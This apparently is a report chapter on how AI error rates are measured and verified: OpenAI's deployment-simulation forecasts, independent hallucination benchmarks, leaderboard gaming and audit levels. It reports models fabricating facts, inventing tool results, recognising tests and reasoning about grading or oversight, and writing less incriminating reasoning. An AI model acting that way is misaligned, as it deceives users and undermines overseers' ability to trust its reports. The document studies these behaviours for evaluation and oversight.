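NIST is trying another way to keep questions secret. In July 2026 it launched a programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen, starting with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* reports that outside organisations can contribute datasets and learn how leading models perform on them, while developers can submit models and see how they compare with others. This deals with leaked questions, but participation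 is voluntary, and developers can still advertise a different figure from their own tests.

### Who could demand registration

Trial registration spread when medical journals refused to publish unregistered trials. No one with similar power requires AI evaluations to be registered. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, report that AI research venues don't require preregistration. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, hosted workshops on it in 2020 and 2021, but they drew few papers compared with the main conference.

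Vaccaro wants conferences, journals and funders to encourage or require registration. That would improve academic tests of AI, but it wouldn't affect the rates in system cards, which companies publish on their own websites without anyone's approval. Customers have more influence over those rates. Carro and colleagues suggest that their protocol could serve as requirements in an evaluation contract, and a hospital could refuse to consider any error rate without a dated plan. A single hospital's refusal could matter a great deal to a company the size of Pieces Technologies, though it might have little effect on OpenAI.

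No registry specifically for commercial AI evaluations appears to exist. Carro and colleagues plan to collect sample evaluations, but only to give other evaluators ideas. They also report that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, preregisters evaluations in its own work.

A developer could register a test today on a general research registry such as OSF, which holds more than 100,000 public registrations, or AsPredicted, a simpler service that Thomas and colleagues used. US law sets a deadline for reporting the results of many trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, but entries on OSF and AsPredicted have no such legal deadline. A developer that disliked its result could leave the entry unchanged, and no public tracker would list the result as overdue.

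## OpenAI's advance forecasts tested against real ChatGPT traffic

In March 2026, OpenAI researchers used one of these general registries, the Open Science Framework, to record forecasts of how often a new model would misbehave in ChatGPT. After the release, they counted how often it did and published the comparison, including where the forecasts were wrong. One of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour they forecast was a narrow form of hallucination, and that forecast was among the less accurate.

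### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, call their method deployment simulation. Suppose a user asks GPT-5.2 about a tax rule, reads the answer and then asks which form to file. The researchers cut the conversation after the second question, which removes GPT-5.2's reply and everything after it. They then proceed in five steps:

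1. They draw a random sample of such cut conversations from recent ChatGPT traffic, with identifying details removed.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply in each conversation.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. An AI grader with fixed instructions looks for each listed kind. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. After the release, the same grader does the same count on the new model's real conversations.

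The fifth step is the unusual one, because a score on an ordinary benchmark doesn't predict anything about everyday use, so nothing that happens after the release can prove it wrong.

### What the researchers registered

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 Thinking, and about 200,000 each came from the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Eleven of the 20 categories concern content that OpenAI doesn't allow, such as hate speech. The other nine mostly concern dishonest or evasive behaviour, such as inventing the results of a web search. The researchers registered predictions in advance only for GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, they worked out afterwards what the method would have predicted.

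They registered three hypotheses about GPT-5.4:

- The simulation would forecast better than the assumption that every rate stays where it was under GPT-5.2.
- It would forecast better than estimates from OpenAI's usual safety test, which uses difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. This comparison covers nine categories of disallowed content.
- No new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear in more than about 0.003% of replies, or one in 35,000.

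For the first two, they registered a scoring rule as well. If the forecast rate is *p* and the grader flags a share *q* of the real replies, the score is

−(*q* log *p* + (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*)).

Lower scores are better, and the best possible forecast is *p* = *q*.

The researchers filed their forecasts on 6 March, which they say was before the release. But the release was probably on 5 March, because the system card has that date and the measurement period, due to start seven days after the release, started on 12 March. Time zones may explain the discrepancy. It doesn't affect the test, because no data from the measurement period existed when the forecasts were filed.

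The second filing, made on 20 April, matters more. In it, the researchers replaced their forecasts after improving the simulation. They didn't look at the outcomes until the next day, so they couldn't have fitted the new forecasts to them. But people had already been using the model for more than six weeks, and readers have to trust that nothing the team learned in that time shaped the improvements. After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found and corrected two mistakes in the figures they were comparing the simulation with.

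| Forecasts | Compared with unchanged rates | Compared with difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Filed 6 March | better in 11 of 20 categories (p = 0.64) | better in 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| Filed 20 April | better in 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | better in 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| After the corrections | better in 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | better in 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

The forecasts filed in March supported neither of the first two hypotheses at the usual threshold of 0.05. The final figures support only the second, and Williams and colleagues warn against treating that result as confirmatory, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. The competing forecast was also fairly weak, because the researchers fitted a line through the results of just three earlier models for each category.

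We know all this because the researchers registered their plan and then listed every change to it. If they had published only the final analysis, nobody outside OpenAI could have known that the March forecasts did worse against the difficult prompts.

### How close the forecasts came

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91, on a log scale, between forecast and observed rates across 60 pairs of category and model. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or about 7.

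These figures are less impressive than they sound, because the most common misbehaviour in the study is more than 100 times as frequent as the rarest, and any forecast that gets the rough order right will correlate strongly with the outcome. Based on the published rates for GPT-5.4, the correlation is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that reuses GPT-5.2's rates. The median error is a factor of about 1.5 for both.

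The simulation was more accurate than the assumption of no change in eight of the 11 categories whose rates rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. This makes it useful as a warning system. However, developers don't know before a release which rates will change, so they can't choose the better method for each category.

In the most quoted result, the simulation correctly predicted whether a rate would go up or down in 12 of 13 larger changes across the three launches, compared with seven of 13 for the difficult prompts. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were in extremism, where no model failed the test, so the prompts couldn't show a direction of change. Including smaller changes, the simulation was right on 20 of 27 and the difficult prompts on 16.

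The test with difficult prompts doesn't cover dishonesty, so all 27 comparisons involve disallowed content and provide no evidence about hallucination. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, a news report on the study, gives the 92% (12 of 13) as the share of error trends that the simulation predicted correctly, but doesn't mention that the method did no better than assuming no change.

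The third hypothesis held, in that the audit found no new kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's traffic. But the 0.003% threshold depends on the audit catching everything that occurs at least ten times in the sample. The evidence for that is thin, since it consists of one fairly common behaviour in GPT-5.1 that the audit would have caught before the release.

### The forecast for fabricated facts

The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

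| Behaviour | Observed, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Observed, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |

The method's biggest success was forecasting the rate of "lying about tools", which includes inventing the results of a search. The rate more than tripled, and the forecast was only 4% too low. For fabricated facts, the forecast was too low by a factor of 2.5. It was less than half of GPT-5.2's rate, while the actual rate was a fifth higher than GPT-5.2's. A forecast of no change would have been off by a factor of only 1.2.

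The fabricated facts category determined the result for the first hypothesis. Summed over all 20 categories, the simulation's score was 0.00065 worse than the score for assuming unchanged rates. Fabricated facts alone made it 0.00100 worse, so without that category the simulation would have scored slightly better than that assumption.

One of the two mistakes was in the same category. The researchers registered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. The wrong number made the assumption of no change look bad and the simulation look good, and the researchers deserve credit for reporting it. Putting both numbers through the scoring formula shows that correcting it accounts for the whole difference between the second and third rows of the first comparison.

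Even a perfect forecast would not have given readers GPT-5.4's hallucination rate, because the grader counts a fabricated fact only when the model presents something as true that its own written reasoning indicates is false. The grader doesn't count a wrong date for a battle, for example, if the model's reasoning shows no doubt. This helps to explain why the observed rate is only 0.32% of replies, while OpenAI found major factual errors in 4.8% of GPT-5's responses on ordinary requests. The two tests differ in other ways too, but most hallucinations probably fall outside this category.

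### A forecast that was 21 times too low

In GPT-5.1, the audit would have caught calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do a sum but acts as if it had searched for information. For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2. They write that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

To find the cause, the researchers also ran GPT-5.4 on conversations that users had begun with GPT-5.4 itself. A perfectly realistic simulation would have matched the real rates, but this one didn't, and the mismatch explains most of the largest errors. The researchers estimate that with a perfectly realistic simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main problem was that they sampled replies through a different system from the one that serves ChatGPT's users,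 and they say they have since fixed this. The fix still needs testing on another release, because they could make this diagnosis only after seeing real GPT-5.4 traffic.

Tool use is harder to simulate than chat. A web search returns different results from one day to the next, and giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the harm that the forecast is meant to prevent. The researchers therefore used a second AI model to simulate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used its coding agent, Codex.

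The researchers then gave a judging model a real and a simulated continuation of each session and asked it to pick the real one. At first it picked the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing, when the stand-in could consult the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services. Realistic-looking sessions don't guarantee accurate forecasts, though, and the researchers didn't publish a comparison of their GPT-5.5 forecasts with what happened after its release.

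### The same grader on both sides

The same AI model, GPT-5 Thinking, judged both the simulated and the real replies. This makes the comparison fair, but the grader's mistakes can cancel out. If it misses half of all fabrications, a model with a true rate of 2% will appear to have a rate of 1% in both the forecast and real traffic, and the forecast will look perfect. Agreement between the two numbers shows that the simulation resembles real use, but both numbers could still be wrong.

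False alarms matter more when rates are this low. A grader that wrongly flagged one sound reply in 500 would account for about 200 of the 322 fabricated facts reported per 100,000 replies. It would add about the same number for every other model, so the rates would seem steadier and easier to forecast than they are. The researchers reused graders that OpenAI had validated for its system cards, but they don't give the graders' error rates for each category.

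The grader also depends on the model's written reasoning to identify dishonest behaviour. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. If a future model shows fewer fabricated facts on this measure, it may have become more honest, or it may write down less of what it is doing.

### Whose conversations count

The forecasts cover only part of OpenAI's traffic. The researchers used conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out ChatGPT Enterprise, temporary chats, Codex and the API (through which other companies' software uses the models). For technical reasons, they also left out every conversation with an attached file.

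These exclusions matter a great deal for hallucination, because a law firm that uploads contracts or a hospital whose software summarises records through the API needs to know how often the model misstates a document. Some ChatGPT users paste in documents, but the study probably misses most of the relevant traffic. It also leaves out the faster models that reply without lengthy reasoning.

Usage also changes over time. For the typical category, a single model's rate varied more from week to week than rates changed from one model to the next. Part of this variation may come from changes OpenAI made to the models' instructions during those weeks. Either way, an error rate measured at launch could be out of date a month later. Williams and colleagues suggest basing forecasts on only the most recent conversations, instead of the longer period they used.

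OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages, so the method couldn't have tested a claim such as one severe error in a million summaries.

Outsiders can read the registered forecasts but not the conversations, so they can't check whether OpenAI reported the observed rates accurately unless they have the kind of access that auditors have.

### Models that recognise a test

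Error rates measured in tests may give a false picture of how AI models perform in everyday use. Developers train models on graded tasks, and a model that detects signs of grading may check its work more carefully or refuse more often than it would with an ordinary user.

The researchers looked for such signs in GPT-5.2's real conversations, in simulated ones and in six groups of conventional tests. For the first measure, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each transcript and judged whether it came from a test. For the other two, AI monitors read the model's reasoning.

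| | Real conversations | Simulated conversations | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript judged to be a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0% to 26.8% |
| Reasoning about grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.8% to 76% |

The signs that a prompt came from a test were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". Among real prompts, only those from users doing homework or trying out the model have these features, and these prompts caused most of the false alarms in real traffic.

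A model can notice that it is being tested without changing its behaviour, so the researchers also had an AI monitor estimate, from 0 to 100, how much thoughts about grading and oversight had influenced each decision. The average was 0.08 in real conversations, about 50 in tests designed to tempt the model into scheming against its overseers, and about 73 in tests where it could cheat for a better score. The gap is very large, although the scores are the monitor's judgements and don't prove cause and effect.

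None of the conventional tests in the comparison measured hallucination, so we don't know how much this distorts published hallucination rates. Quiz questions like those in SimpleQA look a lot like exam questions, and a model that recognised them as a test might guess more or less often than it does with users. Rates measured on ordinary requests should be less distorted.

Tests built from real prompts may not keep working. In a simulation of Codex tasks for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI found signs in 9.6% of cases that the model's reasoning treated the task as a possible test, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. The 0.76% figure isn't directly comparable because the original sessions came from several models. When the judge compared real and simulated sessions, it mistook Astra's simulated sessions for real ones 42.6% of the time, somewhat below the 50% expected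 if the two were indistinguishable.

### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers could run the same kind of simulation if they had realistic conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried this in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* using WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. WildChat's users got free access to older ChatGPT models in return for agreeing to have their conversations published. Sheahan and Carroll had five newer OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the results with OpenAI's private data.

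On average, the forecasts were off by a factor of roughly three. In the main study, which covered three of the models, they were off by an average factor of 2.44 using WildChat and 1.75 using recent private data. Forecasts based on WildChat were also right about which of two models would have the lower rate 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This is surprisingly good for conversations two to three years old, but it is still too rough for most buyers, because with a threefold error, an estimate of 3% means the true rate could be anywhere from 1% to 9%.

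The forecast errors were about 37 times as large in six categories that Sheahan and Carroll associate with tools and longer tasks as in the other categories. The six include those closest to hallucination, which are fabricated facts, concealed uncertainty and lying about tools. A few extreme misses probably inflate the 37-fold figure, because forecasts for all the dishonesty categories were off by an average factor of only 3.6.

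Little in WildChat resembles this kind of work. In about two thirds of the sampled conversations, the user sent at most two messages, and in 3% the user only said hello.

Outsiders also can't see the models' full reasoning. When the researchers hid it from the grader, the average error for the dishonesty categories rose from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0, and the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. Outsiders could check answers against facts without seeing the reasoning, so they could measure ordinary hallucinations on WildChat more easily than fabricated facts as OpenAI defines them.

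A public collection also lets researchers compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four developers answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and GPT-5.4 judged whether each reply was misaligned in any way. The resulting ranking was almost identical to one from Petri, a testing tool made by Anthropic, for the 11 models that appeared in both. The researchers acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models.

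### Forecasts in later system cards

The first published forecasts appeared in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), which covers disallowed content and deceptive behaviour. OpenAI estimated, for instance, that 46.6 of every 100,000 replies from the model would violate its harassment policy (99.9534% compliance). It expected fewer violations in practice because other safeguards also act on the replies, but the study later found 63.4 per 100,000. The revised simulation, which was meant to be more realistic, had forecast 36.5, so it was less accurate than the original.

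OpenAI has continued to use the method but has not extended it to hallucination rates. It again estimated rates of disallowed content from representative conversations for GPT-5.5, and it forecast changes in disallowed content in the GPT-5.6 system card. For GPT-6 Astra, it simulated 54,218 of its employees' Codex tasks and found 34 seriously misaligned actions, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI describes this mainly as evidence about risks inside the company. The hallucination sections for GPT-5.6 and Astra still rely on conversations that users flagged.

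OpenAI could use the same method to forecast ordinary factual errors. It writes that the technique could apply to any property of a model in use, and for GPT-5 it already had a grader that checked claims against the web. Common errors also take far smaller samples to measure than rare misbehaviour. If about 5% of replies contain a major error, 10,000 simulated replies would give the rate to within about 0.4 percentage points, leaving aside the grader's mistakes and any flaws in the simulation.

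## Independent tests of hallucination by outside organisations

Any forecast OpenAI published would still be its own count. Outside organisations can test a model without its developer's help, because anyone can buy access and ask it questions. Their published hallucination rates for well-known models range from about 3% to 92%, mostly because the organisations ask different questions and count different things.

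### Four tests

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests whether models can answer factual questions and whether they decline to answer when they can't. Vectara, a company that sells AI search software, ranks models by how faithfully they summarise documents. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began a benchmark in 2026 and published the first results in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study of how AI assistants answer questions about the news.

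| | AA-Omniscience | Vectara | Full Fact | EBU and BBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 3,000 short factual questions on 42 topics | Summaries of more than 7,700 documents | 22 questions, asked daily for ten weeks | News questions in 14 languages |
| What it measures | Wrong answers, as a share of questions not answered correctly | Summaries with unsupported content, as a share of summaries produced | Factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility | Answers with a significant problem, as a share of all answers |
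| Grader | GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model | Vectara's own detection model | Full Fact's staff | Journalists |
| Who runs it | A company that sells data about AI models | A company that sells AI software | A charity | Public broadcasters |

Artificial Analysis gives models no web access, and Vectara gives them only the document. The broadcasters used consumer versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, which could search the web. Full Fact asks about rules and figures that change, so a chatbot relying on memory would probably do badly.

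A typical AA-Omniscience question concerns the heating value of coke, a fuel made from coal. The correct answer is 24.8 million Btu per ton, so the grader marks 25 as partly correct and 28 as wrong. Jackson and colleagues, who designed the test, tell models that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly. They used GPT-5 to write the questions and concede that the wording may favour OpenAI's models. An OpenAI model now also grades the answers, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, but comparing a short answer with a known one leaves little room for bias.

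Vectara's leaderboard began in 2023 with about 1,000 short documents. In November 2025 it switched to longer ones from fields such as law and medicine. GPT-5 hallucinated in 1.4% of its summaries on the old test and in more than 10% on the new one. Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had a rate of 3.3% on the new test, while its far more capable Gemini 3 Pro had 13.6%. Low rates on this test deserve some suspicion, because a detector that wrongly flagged three in every 100 sound summaries could produce nearly all of that 3.3%. Outsiders can download an open version of the detector, but Vectara uses a commercial version for the leaderboard. Vectara also sells tools for catching hallucinations, so it benefits when people worry about them.

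In the broadcasters' study, journalists from 22 organisations in 18 countries found a significant problem in 45% of the answers they reviewed. That figure includes missing or misleading sources, which affected 31% of answers, so it isn't a hallucination rate. Major accuracy problems affected 20%. The prompts asked the assistants to use the broadcaster's own journalism where possible, which isn't how most people ask about the news. Broadcasters compete with AI assistants for audiences, but that isn't a reason to doubt any particular error they found.

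The study repeated earlier BBC research. Between the two rounds, about six months apart, the share of the assistants' answers to the BBC's questions that had a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%. The assistants probably improved, but the BBC had also changed its questions, which may account for some of the fall.

Full Fact's sample is tiny, but its staff can see how one chatbot's answers vary from day to day. Suppose two chatbots each get 10% of answers wrong. One always gets the same two questions out of 20 wrong, while the other gets each question wrong one day in ten. A user can often catch the second chatbot's errors by asking again, but the first will repeat its errors. Asking each question only once can't distinguish the two.

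In Full Fact's first results, many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods behind the most sensitive questions. However, chatbots presented outdated facts as current and described rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. A test of fixed facts would miss these errors. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* does not name a funder for the project. The charity has received money from Google and Meta in the past, so it should say who is paying for tests of their chatbots.

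### Two rates for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's launch page listed a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra, except on one day, when it listed 2%. Six days after the launch, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 51% for Astra at maximum reasoning effort, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Part of the gap comes from the denominator, because Artificial Analysis leaves out the questions that Astra got right. The company doesn't give Astra's accuracy alongside the 51%, but we can work out a limit from its net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. On the original questions of Jackson and colleagues, the highest net score was 44, achieved by Astra at high effort, so Astra can't have scored more than 44 at maximum effort. If *c* is the share it answered correctly, then

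*c* − 0.51 × (1 − *c*) ≤ 0.44, which gives *c* ≤ 0.63.

Astra therefore answered at most 63% of the questions correctly and at least 19% incorrectly. If errors were counted as a share of all questions, the 51% would fall to perhaps 20% or 25%, which is still far above 4.2%.

The rest of the gap must come from the questions and the conditions. Artificial Analysis selects questions that only an expert could be expected to answer and doesn't let models look anything up. OpenAI's benchmark may not test knowledge, since it seems to count false claims by the model about its own abilities. Even if it does test knowledge, easier questions could produce its figure. If Astra answered 91.8% of them correctly and gave wrong answers to 51% of the rest, it would be wrong on 0.51 × 8.2%, or 4.2%, of all questions.

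The two rates can therefore both be correct, but a law firm can't tell from either one how often Astra will mislead its staff. The outside test does support OpenAI's claim that Astra hallucinates less than Sol. Astra's rate was 45% lower than Sol's on that test and about two thirds lower on OpenAI's benchmark.

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives hallucination rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its successor Carbon and 50% for Astra, all on the newer set of questions. Carbon answered 58% of questions correctly, and its 11% is a share of the other 42%, so it answered between 4% and 5% of all questions wrongly. On the same questions and with the same denominator, Astra's hallucination rate is more than four times Carbon's, but someone who compared Carbon's 4% to 5% with OpenAI's 4.2% for Astra might think the two models were equally reliable.

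### What outsiders can do without a developer's help

Readers can compare Astra and Carbon only because one organisation asked both the same questions. They can't make this comparison from system cards, because each developer chooses its own test.

Even a fair comparison may not produce a clear winner. Carbon answered ten percentage points more questions correctly than Argon, but it also answered about 4.5% of questions wrongly, compared with 2% for Argon. The net score, which subtracts one right answer for each wrong one, favours Carbon. If a wrong answer did more than about four times as much harm as a right answer did good, Argon would be the better choice. Ranking models by hallucination rate alone would be worse, because the lowest rate on the original questions, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that presumably declined to answer almost everything.

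Outsiders can also repeat each other's tests if the tester publishes enough detail. Full Fact has published all 22 of its questions and the answers it considers correct, so anyone can rerun the test or dispute an answer. However, a developer could also use them to correct its chatbot on only those questions before the next report.

A tester can avoid this by using a held-out test set, which is a set of questions kept from developers so that they can't train a model on them. Jackson and colleagues published 600 of their original 6,000 questions and held out the rest. For the new version, Artificial Analysis dropped those 600 and published a fresh sample. Across 86 models, Artificial Analysis found a correlation of 0.991 between net scores on the public and private questions, and the public scores averaged 0.2 points lower.

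That shows the public sample is representative. The company made the comparison in October 2026, when the sample was brand new, so the result doesn't show whether developers leave public questions out of their training data. Repeating the comparison in a year will be more useful, because a model trained on the public questions should then do noticeably better on them than on the private ones.

Readers can't check held-out questions for mistakes. Artificial Analysis found ambiguous questions and errors in its original set and corrected them for the new one. If the answer key for a private question is wrong, a model that answers correctly will be marked as hallucinating, and nobody outside the company can point out the mistake.

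Finally, outsiders can follow a model over time, as long as the test stays the same. When Astra came out, it scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's overall ability index, the same as Sol and five points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, according to TNW. Artificial Analysis then rebuilt the index with harder tasks. In its article of 9 September, Astra scored 53, six points ahead of Sol and level with Claude Fable 5.1. A reader who compared only Astra's two scores might conclude that the model had got worse. Artificial Analysis warns that scores on the two versions of AA-Omniscience can't be compared either.

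### What outsiders cannot see

An outside tester can't always be sure which model it is testing. When Artificial Analysis published its results for Carbon on 28 October, Google had released the model only to selected users. The tester must have had early access, and most customers couldn't check that the tested version was the one they would later get. Artificial Analysis also labels some results for Claude models "default fallback", and an older entry names Claude Opus 4.8 as the fallback for Claude Fable 5, so another model may have written some of the answers in those tests. Artificial Analysis knew about and disclosed these arrangements, but a developer could also change a model's instructions or settings without telling anyone.

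Outside testers see only the model a developer releases, not the developer's private test runs. A developer can try many versions of a model on questions like those in a public benchmark and release the one that scores best. This is ordinary product development if that version really is better, but if the versions are about equally good, it is as misleading as publishing only the best of five test results.

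None of the four organisations can see what users ask chatbots in practice, so they have to guess. A wrong guess can distort the estimated error rate more than grading errors do. If a chatbot is wrong on 20% of hard questions and 1% of easy ones, its error rate in ordinary use is 2.9% when one question in ten is hard and 10.5% when half are.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, a popular public leaderboard, users see two anonymous answers to their question and say which they prefer. The leaderboard measures preference rather than accuracy, but the disputes about it could arise over any outside test that developers care about.

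In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues reported that Chatbot Arena let some developers test several unreleased models privately and publish only the scores they wanted. Meta tested 27 versions in the months before it released Llama 4. If 27 equally good versions each have a score with a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. The researchers also entered two identical copies of one model under different names, and their scores differed by 17 points.

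The site's operators replied that their policy on private testing was public and that every developer could use it. They also disputed the researchers' estimate of how much private testing raised scores. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose own models competed on the leaderboard, so both sides had an interest in the outcome. But even if every developer can test privately, the policy favours companies that can afford to build 27 versions, and readers of the leaderboard couldn't see how many versions had scored lower.

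A different problem arose when Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025 and advertised a score that put Llama 4 Maverick second on the leaderboard. The score belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation, which Meta mentioned in small print but did not release. The public version later ranked about 32nd. The site's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the tested model was customised.

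Critics also accused Meta of training Llama 4 on test questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, denied this and blamed uneven results on early problems with the software that ran the models. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said the company had fudged the results, according to TNW. He told the *Financial Times* in January 2026 that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better scores.

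Both statements can be true, because Al-Dahle denied training on the test questions, while LeCun described choosing the most flattering version of the model for each test. Held-out questions would have prevented such training, but not the selection of versions.

After the Llama 4 dispute, the site's operators published more than 2,000 of the contested comparisons, tightened their rules, and began to treat some scores as provisional until a model had received new votes after its release. New votes remove the effect of luck, because a version that won by chance will fall back towards its true score, but they don't show how many versions a developer tried. They also don't help if the developer has found a version that pleases voters without being more useful. Singh and colleagues had asked for further changes, including a cap on the number of versions a developer can test privately and a ban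 on withdrawing scores.

### Who paid for FrontierMath

A tester's funding can make a result less credible even if nobody manipulates the score. In November 2024, the research institute Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard, previously unpublished mathematics problems. The next month, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, and some of the mathematicians who wrote them hadn't known about its role.

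Epoch admitted that it should have been more open. It said its contract had barred it from disclosing the arrangement until around the launch of o3, and that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke that agreement, but outsiders couldn't check, so readers who thought the test was independent were relying on OpenAI's word.

Epoch then clarified who owned the problems and set aside 50 whose solutions it would not give to OpenAI. When o3 went on sale in April 2025, Epoch tested it and found a score of about 10%. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power or a different selection of problems to get its higher score, and the model on sale wasn't identical to the one announced in December. The difference in scores therefore isn't evidence of cheating, but it does show why somebody other than the developer should test the version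 that customers get.

The 50 problems are a weaker safeguard. OpenAI could still see the questions and work out the answers. The sample is also small. If a model solved 25% of the 50 problems, the 95% Wilson interval would be 15% to 38%, so training on the other problems would have to raise its score on them a great deal for the difference to be detectable.

Leaked solutions are less of a worry for today's models. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and has helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. Leaked solutions can't explain success on problems that nobody had solved. Hallucination tests can't provide this reassurance, because somebody must already know the answer to every question.

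### Testers and the companies they test

Developers have strong reasons to care about Artificial Analysis's results. In *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a June 2026 talk published by Conffab, a company founder calls Artificial Analysis independent and says that Nvidia, Anthropic and Google had all cited it around recent launches. It also works with some of the developers it tests, and on 10 November it launched a benchmark of work with complex visual files in partnership with Google DeepMind. Eight days later, Artificial Analysis's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reported that Google's new model had scored 56% on that benchmark, one point behind the leader, Claude Fable 5.2.

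The company named its partner, which Epoch had not been able to do, and no Google model came first. The partnership also doesn't directly affect AA-Omniscience. But a developer that helps design a test can choose tasks its models do well, even if the tester runs the test fairly.

Artificial Analysis has tried to reduce the risk of gaming by keeping more of its questions private, and private datasets now make up most of its overall index. This protects against training on the answers, as long as developers don't collect the questions sent to their servers during testing. It doesn't address the practice that Singh and colleagues described, because a developer choosing between 27 versions needs only their scores. To address that, a tester would have to publish the score of every version a developer submitted, including those never released.

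## Audits with access to a developer's records

An audit gives an outsider access to a developer's records, data or systems. An auditor could therefore see how many versions of a model the developer tried and what users ask it, which testers without that access can't see.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) set out a detailed plan for such audits in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They use "frontier" to mean general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the best. They want auditors to check developers' claims and practices on four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. Hallucination belongs under unintended behaviour, which includes harm from unreliable performance. False medical information is one of their examples of a harmful failure.

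They also want auditors to examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can mislead people about the rest. For instance, a customer can learn little about a company's cheaper model from an audit of its flagship model's hallucination rate. Some of the plan's 48 contributors work for organisations that test or certify AI and could gain business from the plan.

### Four levels of assurance

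Audits differ in how much the auditor checks rather than takes on trust. Brundage and colleagues therefore define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that readers know how far to rely on an audit's conclusions.

In an AAL-1 (limited assurance) audit, auditors examine one system over a few weeks or months. They can query several versions of the model, read its reasoning and switch off its safety filters, but they accept most of the developer's written statements. After three weeks, they might report finding no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. To check a hallucination rate, they could put their own questions to the version the developer tested, but they couldn't tell whether the developer had measured five rates and published the best one.

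At AAL-2 (moderate assurance), the auditors spend months gathering most of the evidence for their conclusions themselves. They get partial access to the model's internals, samples of training and testing logs, records of the company's computer use, and interviews with staff. They also repeat some of the company's tests. According to Brundage and colleagues, this can expose carelessness and cherry-picked results. The auditors can't detect sophisticated fraud this way, because they still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them and that the records they sampled are typical.

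An AAL-3 (high assurance) audit lasts for years. The auditors have full access to every model, may examine any decision, and follow major training runs and releases as they happen. If a hallucination rate no longer held after an update, they could report that without waiting for the next audit. A company could still fool them by tampering with the monitoring equipment.

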